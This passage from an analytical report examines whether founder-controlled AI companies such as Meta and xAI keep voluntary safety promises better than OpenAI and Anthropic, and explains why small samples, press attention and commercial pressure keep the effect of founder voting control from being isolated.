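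Delaying its biggest training run must have set OpenAI back in such a close race, but the framework seems to require halting development, not just pausing one run. OpenAI kept the spirit of its promise for a while, but it began rewriting the framework as soon as the promise applied, and it has since released Astra.

Anthropic kept a less burdensome commitment in May 2025, when it switched on stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer show that a new model fell below its threshold. It later described the burden as reasonable. That same month, it had narrowed the matching security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said the threats in question did not call for that protection, but the change made the standard easier to meet just as it began to apply.

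The longest-standing promise that a controlling founder appears to have kept is Zuckerberg's 2019 promise to carry out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. But obeying a ruling usually means restoring or deleting a few posts, which is a small burden for Meta. Meta also kept its promise to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but only after it had launched a better model.

Neither promise required Zuckerberg to make a sacrifice comparable to delaying a flagship model, so neither is a strong test of the argument that controlling founders can keep difficult promises because investors cannot dismiss them. Meta's promise to stop development was a better test, since Zuckerberg could have kept it however much shareholders complained. Meta deleted it the day before launching Muse Spark. This is only one case, and Meta deserves some credit for adopting a stricter risk test at the same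 time, but Zuckerberg, the best-protected founder in the industry, did not hold out longer than Anthropic.

### Why these cases cannot isolate control

Ten of the thirteen reversals in the table come from companies run by Musk or Zuckerberg, and the three at Twitter are closer to one observation than to three. Musk might reverse policy just as abruptly if he held only 20% of the votes. Zuckerberg moves more slowly and his decisions last longer, so personality evidently matters, but two people are too few to measure how much.

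If founder-controlled companies dropped a given promise within a year 60% of the time and other companies did so 30% of the time, the difference would be very large. Even then, by a rough calculation, researchers would need about 40 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of statistical significance, and there are fewer than 40 leading AI developers in the world.

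Press coverage distorts the count further. Suppose two companies each make ten reversals a year, and reporters notice eight at the one with a famous owner and four at the other. The first will seem to reverse itself twice as often. Openness can distort the count in the opposite direction. Anthropic publishes old versions of its policy and marks the changes, so anyone can list its reversals, while a company that quietly edits a web page may appear to have made none.

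Commercial pressure is the hardest influence to separate, because it reached every company at about the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their promises to depend partly on what rivals do, and both gave competition as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement. Founder voting control cannot explain a retreat by companies without a controlling founder, but it might explain part of Meta's or xAI's, in addition to commercial pressure.

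A cleaner test would compare how one company treats its promises before and after its founder loses voting control but stays in charge. Twitter's sale is the closest case so far, but it gave the company a controlling owner instead of removing one. It also changed the chief executive and most of the staff within weeks, which makes the effect of voting control hard to isolate.
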